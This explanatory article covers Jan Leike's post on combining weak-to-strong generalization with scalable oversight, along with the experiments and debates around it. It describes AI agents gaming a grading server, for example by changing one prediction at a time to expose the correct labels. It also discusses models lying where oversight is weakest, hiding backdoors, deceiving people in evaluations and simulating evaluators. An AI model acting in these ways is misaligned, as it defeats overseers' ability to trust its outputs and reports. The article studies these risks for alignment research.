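# Jan Leike's "Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight"

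## The post and the supervision problem it addresses

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* is a short post about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It addresses how to train an AI system to do good work when people can no longer tell whether the work is good. Jan Leike published it in his Substack newsletter in December 2023, while co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and now works at Anthropic, a competitor.

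Leike wrote the post to explain how weak-to-strong generalization fitted in with scalable oversight, an existing approach to the same problem in which AI assistants help people judge difficult work. A research paper he co-authored prompted the post. In that paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on answers from much smaller ones and measured whether the large models could outperform the small ones. OpenAI called it the Superalignment team's first paper in its 14 December announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

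Leike's main claim is that weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight are complementary. Either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both, and he sketched eight ways to combine them. He disliked relying on generalization alone, because that means trusting a model where nobody can check it. He preferred to use it alongside other checks, since a lying model has a harder time staying consistent when people have many ways to catch it. In his view, the methods only have to work on systems somewhat better than people at alignment research, which can then take on the harder job of aligning much stronger systems. The post offers arguments and plans, and nearly all the measurements behind them are in the paper.

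### Training on human judgments

Developers usually make an AI assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text from an enormous collection. Finetuning then trains the model on far fewer examples to change how it uses those abilities. The pretrained version of GPT-4, for instance, was good at continuing text but did not readily follow instructions.

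Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has been a core part of the second stage. Suppose the task is to write computer programs. The model writes two programs for the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each program a score based on the request, and training adjusts it to score the preferred programs above the rejected ones. Then the first model writes more programs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring programs. A limited number of human judgments can therefore guide a great deal of training.

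The reward model is trained only on which program people chose, not on whether the program is good. This weakness is easy to miss when programs are short. A competent programmer can read a twenty-line program, run it and spot the mistake, so the program people choose is usually the better one.

Burns and colleagues use the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People want to know whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, and whether it is safe to run. Nobody can read all of it, so a reviewer tries a few features, reads the model's own summary, and prefers whichever program makes the better impression. Training then doesn't penalize flaws that reviewers miss, and a reassuring summary earns a good score whether or not it is true.

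Hiring more reviewers does not fix this. Independent, random errors would mostly cancel out over many judgments, but if reviewers all overlook the same kind of flaw, the reward model learns that this kind of flaw doesn't matter, and each added judgment reinforces the mistake.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a slide about the problem from a talk Leike gave in January 2023. The slide compares two lines. One is the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which keeps rising, and the other is the difficulty of the tasks an overseer can evaluate, which stays about level. Human feedback stops being a dependable guide after the lines cross. Leike made the same point in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, where he said that RLHF will not scale because it assumes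 that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

That was a forecast about future systems, and Burns and colleagues put it a little more cautiously. They wrote that it is "unclear" how a superhuman model would generalize what people taught it to behavior that people cannot supervise. It might generalize well, but RLHF gives no particular reason to expect it to. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike wrote that developers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. He wrote that the problem remained unsolved for models whose output developers can no longer understand.

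### Scalable oversight improves the labels

In machine learning, a label is the answer or judgment attached to a training example, such as "this program is safe" or "the first program is better". Scalable oversight keeps the basic scheme of RLHF and tries to improve the labels. Leike defined it to Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

Most of these techniques assume that judging work is often easier than producing it. Leike gave the example of research, where it is much easier to read a paper and see that the idea is good and the experiments work than to write it. An assistant can use this difference to help people find bugs in code. People are bad at finding bugs themselves, but a programmer can usually confirm one once somebody points to the line and explains what goes wrong there.

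Recursive reward modeling (RRM) builds on this in steps. People first train an AI assistant to criticize programs, judging its criticisms themselves. They then use that assistant to judge the programs of a more capable system. That system can supply the assistant for the next round, so people work up to evaluating the million-line program through several easier evaluations.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, often a person. One system would argue that the million-line program is safe to run, and the other would argue that it is not and have to show which lines are harmful. The judge then has to settle a dispute about a few lines, helped by the second system, which is as capable of exposing a false argument as the first is of making one.

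Task decomposition splits work into parts small enough for someone to judge. A reviewer who cannot assess a whole program may be able to judge whether one function matches its description and whether two functions work together. The method depends on how well the work is split, because some faults come from the way hundreds of sound parts interact and do not show up in any one of them.

Burns and colleagues note that all three need a task that can be split into parts or is easier to judge than to do. The methods also have to keep working as the systems improve. Sang and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of scalable oversight, and call it overly optimistic to assume that people with assistants will stay ahead of the models they supervise. RRM partly addresses this because the assistants improve along with the systems, but finding out whether they improve fast enough requires experiments.

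Filan raised a different worry in the interview. People reject RLHF for hard tasks because it rewards what sounds right to them. But they also train the assistant by judging its criticisms, so they might get an assistant whose criticisms merely sound right, and then use it to train the next one. Each round would make the supervisors more confident but no more accurate. Leike agreed this was a valid concern and one of the main questions to answer about scalable oversight, and he thought researchers could measure it.

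In one of Leike's proposed measurements, researchers plant a subtle bug in a copy of a program and train a model to tell the sound version from the faulty one. They then ask the same model, or a version of it trained with RLHF, to critique the faulty program. Leike called the difference between how often the model identifies the faulty version and how often its critique mentions the bug the discriminator-critique gap. If the gap is large, the model can detect many problems that its critiques leave out, and people who depend on those critiques will miss them. Filan objected that the detection rate has the same weakness as everything else, since a model might learn to detect what looks like a problem. Leike replied that people can check why a planted bug makes the program worse, which is much easier than finding it, though he took back the term "ground truth" (labels known to be correct) for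 the result. The test seems useful for that reason, but it only covers flaws that someone has managed to plant and confirm.

### Weak-to-strong generalization accepts weak labels

The second approach leaves the labels as they are. People judge what they can, make mistakes, and train the strong model on the resulting labels. Researchers work on how the model learns from these labels, so that it performs better than the people who supplied them. They call the people the weak supervisor and the model the strong student.

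Burns and colleagues explain how a student model could outperform its teacher by pointing to what the student has already learned. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned in pretraining how to tell whether code follows a set of instructions. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the many distinctions the model can draw is the one people care about, and partly wrong labels may be enough for that. Researchers call this eliciting what a model "knows", which means getting its answers to reflect information it already has.

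Leike uses truth as an example. People cannot check a model's answers to the hardest questions, but they can label answers to easier ones, with some errors, and train the model to extend the concept "true" to the rest. For the million-line program, they would label many shorter programs as safe or unsafe and then ask the model whether the long one is safe.

In this example, at least two rules would account for the labels on the short programs, "this code is safe" and "a human reviewer would call this code safe". They differ only where the reviewers were wrong, and there the second rule fits the labels better. Ordinary training pushes a model to fit its labels. A student that learns the second rule will reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, and on the million-line program it will predict what a baffled reviewer would say. But the first rule may be easier for the model to learn. In *scalable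 oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh credits the researcher Roger Grosse with the point that the structure of the data could be easier to pick up than the quirks of the person labeling it. That is plausible, but it depends on the model, the task and the kind of mistakes the supervisors make. Burns and colleagues ran their experiments to see how far it holds, using small models in place of human supervisors.

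Ansh describes the two approaches as orthogonal, meaning progress on one neither requires nor rules out progress on the other. Scalable oversight tries to make the overseer stronger than the system, restoring the usual situation where the teacher is more capable than the learner. In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer remains weaker than the system, and the aim is to make that weakness matter less.

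The two approaches also differ in what people can check afterwards. If a critique or a debate exposes a bug in the long program, someone can look at the line in question. When a student model trained on weak labels classifies the program as safe, the only support for that verdict is that the method worked on other programs whose quality people could establish. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes this kind of generalization as hard to verify if people do not have the ground truth.

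### The plan the methods were meant to serve

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. OpenAI committed to the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Leike told Filan that the team planned to first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research, and then have it work on the rest of the problem.

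The first step is to align that system, using methods such as scalable oversight. The second is to check its alignment, because a system that only pretends to be helpful could produce research that looks sound but gives it more power once people act on it. Leike wanted to do this with validation methods that are not used in training, so that they provide independent evidence. He mentioned interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and tests of how a model generalizes from easy problems to hard ones. If the system passes, it works on aligning its more capable successor, and the process repeats with that successor.

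Filan asked what would be left for such a system to do, since anyone able to align it might seem to have solved the problem already. He also worried that the system would have to be clever, inventive and have a good understanding of how AI systems go wrong. Leike answered that the first system could be useful on small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. He thought superintelligence would probably need quite different methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees, that nobody yet knew how to develop. He said it was ultimately an empirical question whether models would become good at research before they became good at deceiving people.

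The plan makes the supervision problem more pressing, because research is hard for people to judge. In 2023 Leike imagined the equivalent of millions of researchers doing more work than people could look at. In *Alignment is not solved* he still supports the plan but sounds less worried about supervision. He says people will be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since alignment research is their own field. The two remarks are compatible, because an expert may understand any single experiment but have time to read only a tiny share of them. A good deal then depends on how the unread ones are checked.

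Leike measures how far a system is above human level in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of "effective" pretraining compute, which is the computing power used to pretrain a model, adjusted upward for more efficient training methods. Each OOM is a factor of ten. The post's methods are for models up to roughly four OOMs above human level, while superintelligence begins somewhere past ten. Leike calls the measure a "pretty imperfect proxy" for ability, partly because no model matches people evenly across all tasks. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 would have beaten anyone at a trivia quiz but lost to most educated people at arithmetic.

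## What the weak-to-strong experiments showed and did not show

In 2023 nobody had a model much better than people at the work people wanted to supervise, and anyone who did would have had no answer key for grading it. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with small models. To avoid the other two problems, they used an ordinary large model in place of a superhuman one and chose tasks with known correct answers.

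### The three models and the score

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the computing power used to pretrain them ranged over seven orders of magnitude. In one task, a model read a science question and a proposed answer, then gave the probability that the answer was correct.

The researchers make the weak supervisor by finetuning a small model on half of the questions, using correct labels. The small model then labels the other half and gets some of them wrong. The researchers finetune a large model on those flawed labels to make the strong student. They also finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's performance is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the large model can do when it is trained well. All three models take the same test, which the researchers grade against the correct answers.

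They then work out how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student has covered, and call this the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student does as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A negative PGR means it does worse than its supervisor.

One of the paper's smaller experiments tested object recognition in photographs from the ImageNet collection. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled 56.6 percent of the test photographs correctly. The student used DINO, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The student got 64.2 percent right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5 percent.

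A high PGR does not necessarily mean a good model. A less capable version of DINO reached 60.7 percent accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent with correct ones. It was less accurate than the first student, but its PGR was higher because it recovered 57.8 percent of a much smaller gap.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

The main experiments covered three kinds of task, and the results differed a good deal between them.

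The 22 language tasks covered skills such as common sense, ethical judgment and reading comprehension. The researchers turned each into a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score 50 percent. Plain training on weak labels worked fairly well on these tasks. Students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when their supervisors were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Larger students tended to recover a larger share, which is encouraging if the gap between people and models is going to widen.

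In chess, where the models had to find the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess, the trend went the other way, and PGR fell as the student grew for a given supervisor. PGR could exceed 40 percent when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student, but it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

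Since small gaps worked better than large ones, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several steps. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next. This method, called bootstrapping, resembles Leike's plan to have each aligned system help align its successor. With two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising where it had previously levelled off. But in early trials, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

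Reward modeling is the setting closest to how developers align their models, and it gave the worst results. The models had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even with supervisors not much smaller than themselves. "Ground truth" is also a weaker standard here than in chess because it is only what the human raters chose, so a reward model with a PGR of 1 would still share the raters' blind spots.

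The researchers improved these results somewhat by first training the student to continue the conversations in the dataset, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the qualities of a good reply more prominent in the model's internal representations. But people or stronger models had written some of those replies, so the student may have benefited slightly from the better supervision that the experiment was meant to withhold. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling was so much harder than the language tasks.

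### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from a change to the training target on the language tasks. In ordinary training, the target is the weak label, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor has to give way even when it is right. The confidence loss lets the student keep some of its own opinion. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own hardened prediction

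"Hardened" means rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The number α sets how much weight the student's predictions get. The researchers used a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α gradually from zero at the start of training, when a student has learned little about the task.

Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student gives it 0.8. Training without the confidence loss moves the student toward 0.3. With the confidence loss, the student's 0.8 is replaced by 1 and averaged with the supervisor's 0.3, with weight α on the student's value. If α is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still rates the answer as probably correct. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident.

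This raised the median PGR across the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In a few cases, the student agreed more with the correct answers than with its training labels.

The same formula reinforces the student's opinion when the student is wrong, so it should help only if the student is usually right in a disagreement. That fits the finding that it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also needs some outside information, because the researchers hardened the predictions by setting the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counted as a yes, knowing they had balanced the datasets that way. They considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers. That could include judging a program as safe or unsafe, but not writing one.

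Burns and colleagues released their code, and others have since repeated the experiment with public models. The research group EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so its advantage could fairly easily be due to chance. EleutherAI pointed out that the original experiments had also shown little benefit from this loss at about this size. None of EleutherAI's other changes helped consistently, including one in which the student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels.

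The basic effect seems solid on language tasks, but the increase to 80 percent depends on a very large gap between the two models.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student that fitted its weak labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them and score a PGR of 0. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student fitting those labels imperfectly.

Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, so this isn't a usable method.

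Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, but this encouraging result may depend on the supervisors being small language models. Large language models aren't specifically trained to predict a small model's errors. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, though, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy.

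To see how much this matters, the researchers made copying trivial. At the end of each question, they added a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked the student for its own answer. The student could then match its training labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the loss still helped on several tasks.

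This is an extreme case, because no real model would have its supervisor's verdict written into every question. But the kind of mistake also mattered in a less artificial experiment, where the researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, the student could largely ignore them and do far better than its labels. When the errors followed a simple pattern, such as always mislabeling the longest questions, the student picked up the pattern quickly. Human errors surely follow some patterns, for instance when reviewers trust a program too much because it looks tidy, but nobody knows which of these experiments they resemble most.

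### Answers already seen in pretraining

A second problem is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included simple science questions with their answers. The weak labels may have done little more than elicit answers that capable people had already written down. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, and could be harder to elicit.

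The ImageNet experiment was partly a response to the concern about leakage. DINO was pretrained without labels, so it could not have been recalling them, yet it still recovered 41.5 percent of the gap. This is useful evidence that leakage does not explain all of the recovery, but it comes from a simple image task, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

Later work confirms that the effect depends heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another at different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies, using labels from a weaker supervisor with about a billion parameters. Early snapshots did not outperform the supervisor. Later ones did, but the improvement eventually levelled off. Snapshots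 also did better when a simple classifier could predict the relevant judgment from their internal representations before this training. This supports the idea that weak labels bring out something the stronger model has already learned, but it doesn't settle whether the model learned it from human answers in its pretraining data.

### What the 2023 experiments left out

No human supervised the strong models in these experiments. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children supervise a strong model, which would at least test supervision that contains human mistakes. The experiments also didn't use scalable oversight, so they give no direct evidence about combining it with weak-to-strong generalization.

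The researchers also did not use the reward models to train anything. They measured only how well the models predicted preferences. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike asked whether such a reward model remains reliable when used for training, and later experiments have tested this.

A less obvious limitation is that the researchers checked their results against correct answers many times while choosing what to try. Such checks would be impossible with a truly superhuman model. To guard against choosing methods that worked only on the cases they had checked, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

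### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had AI agents work on the problem. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a newer one with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chat reply people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

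Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and could share findings and code with the others. It sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels, and the server returned a PGR. The agents devised a wide range of methods. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representations, and scored 0.75. Another rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swapped places, and scored 0.93. Some of these methods rely more on what the student can work out without labels than on generalization from weak ones, which the researchers deliberately allowed.

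The comparison with the human researchers favors the agents. The two people were tuning older methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. Unlimited attempts let an agent keep whatever happens to suit the test questions, and one agent did this systematically by training from many random starting points and building on the luckiest run. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of development.

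Results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post about the study, reported that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The researchers adjusted its settings for the new tasks but did not change the method itself. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgment, which was much poorer on code. The best method's 0.47 was still about double the human baseline, so the agents had found a method that was useful beyond the original dataset.

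The agents also found ways to cheat. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the PGR, which revealed the correct label. The human researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic's automated researchers worked on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure instead of PGR, and another model read their transcripts. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

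Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels using the student's own preferences, and trains on the result. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its news post, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, below the best method. No trial of the best method at this scale has been reported. The researchers suspect that their way of measuring Sonnet 4's preferences was too crude, because they asked only for a one-word choice between two replies. They may be right, but so far only small models have shown large gains.

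Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to make judgments that have no clear score, such as whether a research project is worth doing. The agents made such fast progress on weak-to-strong generalization because a server could grade every attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure generalization on a task they cannot evaluate. To compute a PGR for judging research projects, someone would first need a set of projects whose worth they already knew.

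## The post's proposals and the arguments for them

The eight combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* differ mainly in what they use weak-to-strong training for. Leike described each in a few sentences and expected the choice between them to depend on "engineering details".

### The eight combinations

Three of the post's proposals use weak-to-strong training to produce the reward model or judge. With recursive reward modeling (RRM), people compare outputs with an AI assistant's help, and developers train their most powerful model on those comparisons to serve as the reward model. With debate, people judge a set of debates, and a strong model learns to extend their judgments to new debates. With task decomposition, a model splits a task until the parts cannot be split further, and a reward model trained on human preferences supervises the work on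 those parts.

Two other proposals apply weak-to-strong training to the acting model, the one that writes the program. In the first, developers train the model this way using human demonstrations, then use the resulting model in scalable oversight, for instance as a critic. In the second, they train the model with scalable oversight before applying weak-to-strong training. The first proposal should give people a more capable assistant. The benefit of the second is less clear, since Leike does not say where the weak labels would come from.

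Another combination Leike describes is to divide the tasks between the two methods. People use scalable oversight wherever they can judge the work with assistance. They rely on generalization everywhere else, such as on tasks that are no easier to judge than to do, on tasks with very little supervision data, and in conditions after release that differ from those in training.

The remaining two proposals use one method to check the other. Developers can train a model with scalable oversight and then evaluate it with a weak-to-strong reward model. Or they can train the model with a weak-to-strong reward model and then have people look for faults in its behavior, with the same model assisting them. A few months earlier, Leike had told Filan about a similar idea, training one model with each method and having the two models check each other's answers.

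### From a human judgment to a trained agent

Suppose developers use RRM with weak-to-strong training, and a model writes two versions of a large program. An assistant from an earlier round of training points out a line in the first version that exposes users' passwords. The reviewer confirms the problem and picks the second version. After many such comparisons, the developers have a dataset with fewer mistakes than unaided reviewers would have made, although the assistant will have missed some problems.

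The developers then train their strongest model on this dataset, using a method meant to keep it from copying the remaining mistakes. One candidate is extra training on conversations, which improved reward modeling in 2023. The resulting reward model scores new programs that nobody has reviewed, and the developers use those scores to train the agent that writes the programs.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers pick the better program 70 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with an assistant, and that the strong ceiling is 95 percent. With a PGR of 0.2, about the most that plain training achieved on reward modeling in 2023, the reward model would reach 75 percent from the unaided labels and 87 percent from the assisted ones. Weak-to-strong training adds five points to the unaided labels but only two to the assisted ones, because better labels leave a smaller gap to recover. PGR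 might rise with better labels because the gap is smaller, as in chess, but it could fall if the assistant mostly catches careless slips, since the remaining mistakes would be more systematic and easier for the student to copy.

Ansh proposes a variant in which reviewers also record their confidence, and the reward model learns only from the confident choices. This should remove many doubtful labels, but it keeps people's confident mistakes. His other proposal is to have a person split a task among copies of a weaker model, and to train a stronger model to imitate the whole arrangement. Adding noise to the labels might discourage the stronger model from simply simulating its supervisors.

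Most of these schemes use the reward model's scores to train another model, which will find and exploit any flaws in the scoring. If a weak-to-strong reward model isn't robust enough to be used this way, Burns and colleagues suggest treating it as an "oracle" that people question by hand and whose answers they could use to work toward a more robust solution.

### What the term covers

Ansh thinks researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction, mix them freely, and compare any method from one against methods from the other. He says they had stayed separate because weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the gap between the models is large, but scalable oversight experiments need a weaker model that is competent enough to follow instructions. At the end of 2023, a model weak enough to leave a large gap was too weak to take part in a debate or use a critique.

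Others have questioned whether weak-to-strong generalization is a method. In 2025, one reader on a forum for alignment researchers pointed out that the original paper had introduced it as an analogy, with a small model standing in for a human supervisor. On that reading, it is a model of the problem that scalable oversight tries to solve, and it makes little sense to "combine" the two. The reader also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model is not deceptive and could supply its own. Someone replied that weak-to-strong generalization is a phenomenon, and a research area within scalable oversight. They said that a full procedure, specifying how people give examples and how the student learns from them, could be an alignment technique that uses the phenomenon. They added that the eventual aim should still be for people to be the weak teachers.

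Writers still use the terms "scalable oversight" and "weak-to-strong generalization" loosely. Anthropic describes its weak-to-strong task as a "proxy for scalable oversight", which fits the reader's interpretation. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* categorizes a paper on scaling laws for scalable oversight as weak-to-strong generalization.

In describing the eight combinations, Leike usually writes that developers would apply their "best" weak-to-strong technique, without naming one. If that technique is ordinary finetuning, RRM plus weak-to-strong training is just RRM with a very capable reward model. The combination becomes a distinct proposal only when someone specifies a method, such as the confidence loss, that changes how the student treats its labels.

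### The leap of faith

Leike himself raises a serious objection to weak-to-strong training. When people use it on work they cannot evaluate, they have no ground truth to check the results against, so they have to take what he calls a "leap of faith on generalization". They may have plenty of evidence from other tasks and be able to check a few cases at enormous expense. But he expects a superhuman model to understand when people are taking the leap, which makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". A model could answer honestly about every short program, where reviewers might catch a lie, and then lie about the million-line one. More tests on short programs would not reveal this.

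Scalable oversight has a version of the same problem, which Leike described in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He sorted tasks into levels by how many rounds of assistants people need to judge them. A model might know better than its trainers which level a task is at, and misbehave only on tasks above the level they can check. Leike said he didn't know how people would reliably tell the levels apart.

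In their plan, Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and therefore will not be deceptive. Weak-to-strong training would then draw out the abilities of a safe model, and any wrong answers would be mistakes rather than lies. Leike was one of Burns's co-authors, but he takes the possibility of lying much more seriously in the post.

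The assumption also covers less than it did in 2023, because developers now do far more reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that early models trained this way worried him. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. He reports that later models improved considerably, but the assumption is about pretrained models, so it still doesn't cover a student that has already had this further training.

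The paper's plan depends on several other assumptions. The strong model must have a concept such as honesty, in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. Whatever training elicits must withstand optimization, or the plan must need very little optimization. Moderately superhuman models must be able to finish the alignment work, and must exist long enough before superintelligence arrives. People must also be able to make these models safe enough without first settling philosophical questions about human values. Burns and colleagues did not assume that these conditions hold by default, and wanted researchers to test them or make them true.

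Ansh suggests also testing methods under the opposite assumption, that the strongest model is scheming against its developers. One team would produce copies of the model that try to undermine a method, and another would have to show that the method still works. He thinks this test would be too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods. For example, a method that analyzes a model's internals would be tested on copies whose internals the first team had deliberately shaped, and a real scheming model probably couldn't shape its own internals this way. But without such a test, he finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, though he does not consider this fatal. A commenter on his post was more pessimistic and expected no weak-to-strong method to pass, though some scalable oversight methods might.

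Leike replies that people can benefit from weak-to-strong training without trusting a model on tasks they can't check. One use is to reduce the number of labels people must produce. Suppose it takes a day to judge a program properly with an assistant. People could judge two hundred programs and have a student model extend those judgments to twenty thousand similar ones. They could check any of the twenty thousand, so they could measure how well the student had done from a random sample without checking the rest. This is close to Leike's original plan, which he told Filan was to rely only on generalization to tasks of the same kind as those people had checked.

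The other use is validation. If a weak-to-strong reward model gives a low score to a program that passed scalable oversight, people have a reason to recheck it. A high score would be weaker evidence, since the model might have learned to miss the same flaws as the reviewers, but it would not be the only evidence.

The reply works for these uses, but not for all eight combinations. Relying on generalization where oversight is unavailable still requires the leap. Training an agent with a reward model that scores work beyond what people and their assistants can judge also requires it, unless some other method can check the result.

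### Whether a lying model would get caught

Leike argues for using many methods together because it is hard to lie consistently. Suppose a model hides a backdoor in a program and says the program is safe. That claim has to fit what the model says about each part of the program separately, and the criticisms it writes when acting as an assistant. Its answers also have to be compatible when people ask the same question in different ways, in conversations that share no information. Copies of the model trained on human labels should agree with it, and its claims should fit what researchers understand of its inner workings. Leike also lists consistency with the rules of logic and probability, and with the model's own interpretation of broad directives such as "love humanity".

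Leike writes that a model that passes every check is either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes it harder for a lying model to pass, so developers need enough checks that even their best model couldn't lie and pass them all.

This seems right for a model that has to invent a story and keep it consistent. But the post offers no way to measure how capable a model must be to get a lie past a given set of checks, and the best model keeps improving. Adding checks also helps less if they miss the same lies. Two checks that each miss one lie in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same ones.

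Some overlap is likely, because several of Leike's checks use copies of the same model and several rely on human judgment. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety research. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence than they appear if all ten share a false assumption. Burns and colleagues had already warned that alignment plans that look different often depend on "heavily correlated assumptions".

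A model could also be consistently wrong without lying in Leike's sense, if it has learned to answer as a reviewer would. Its critiques would then mention only the bugs a reviewer would recognize, and a copy trained on human labels may agree with it because both have learned to predict what people would say.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call such a system an evaluation simulator. They prove, in a formal model of training, that if the evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, because it would give the same answers as an honest system throughout training and so receive the same feedback.

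These theorems leave open the possibility that weak-to-strong training works. The first assumes a system that satisfies its training objective perfectly, whereas the students in the 2023 experiments outperformed their supervisors because they fitted the labels imperfectly. The second shows only that a simulator is possible, and only if training does not favor some systems over others that perform equally well. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on training favoring the honest system.

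There is also evidence that simple consistency tests can find something other than a model's knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied a method for finding a model's knowledge in its internal activity. The method relies on the principle that if a statement is probably true, its negation is probably false. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy this test. One example is whether a character in the prompt would agree with the statement, since someone who accepts a claim will normally reject its negation.

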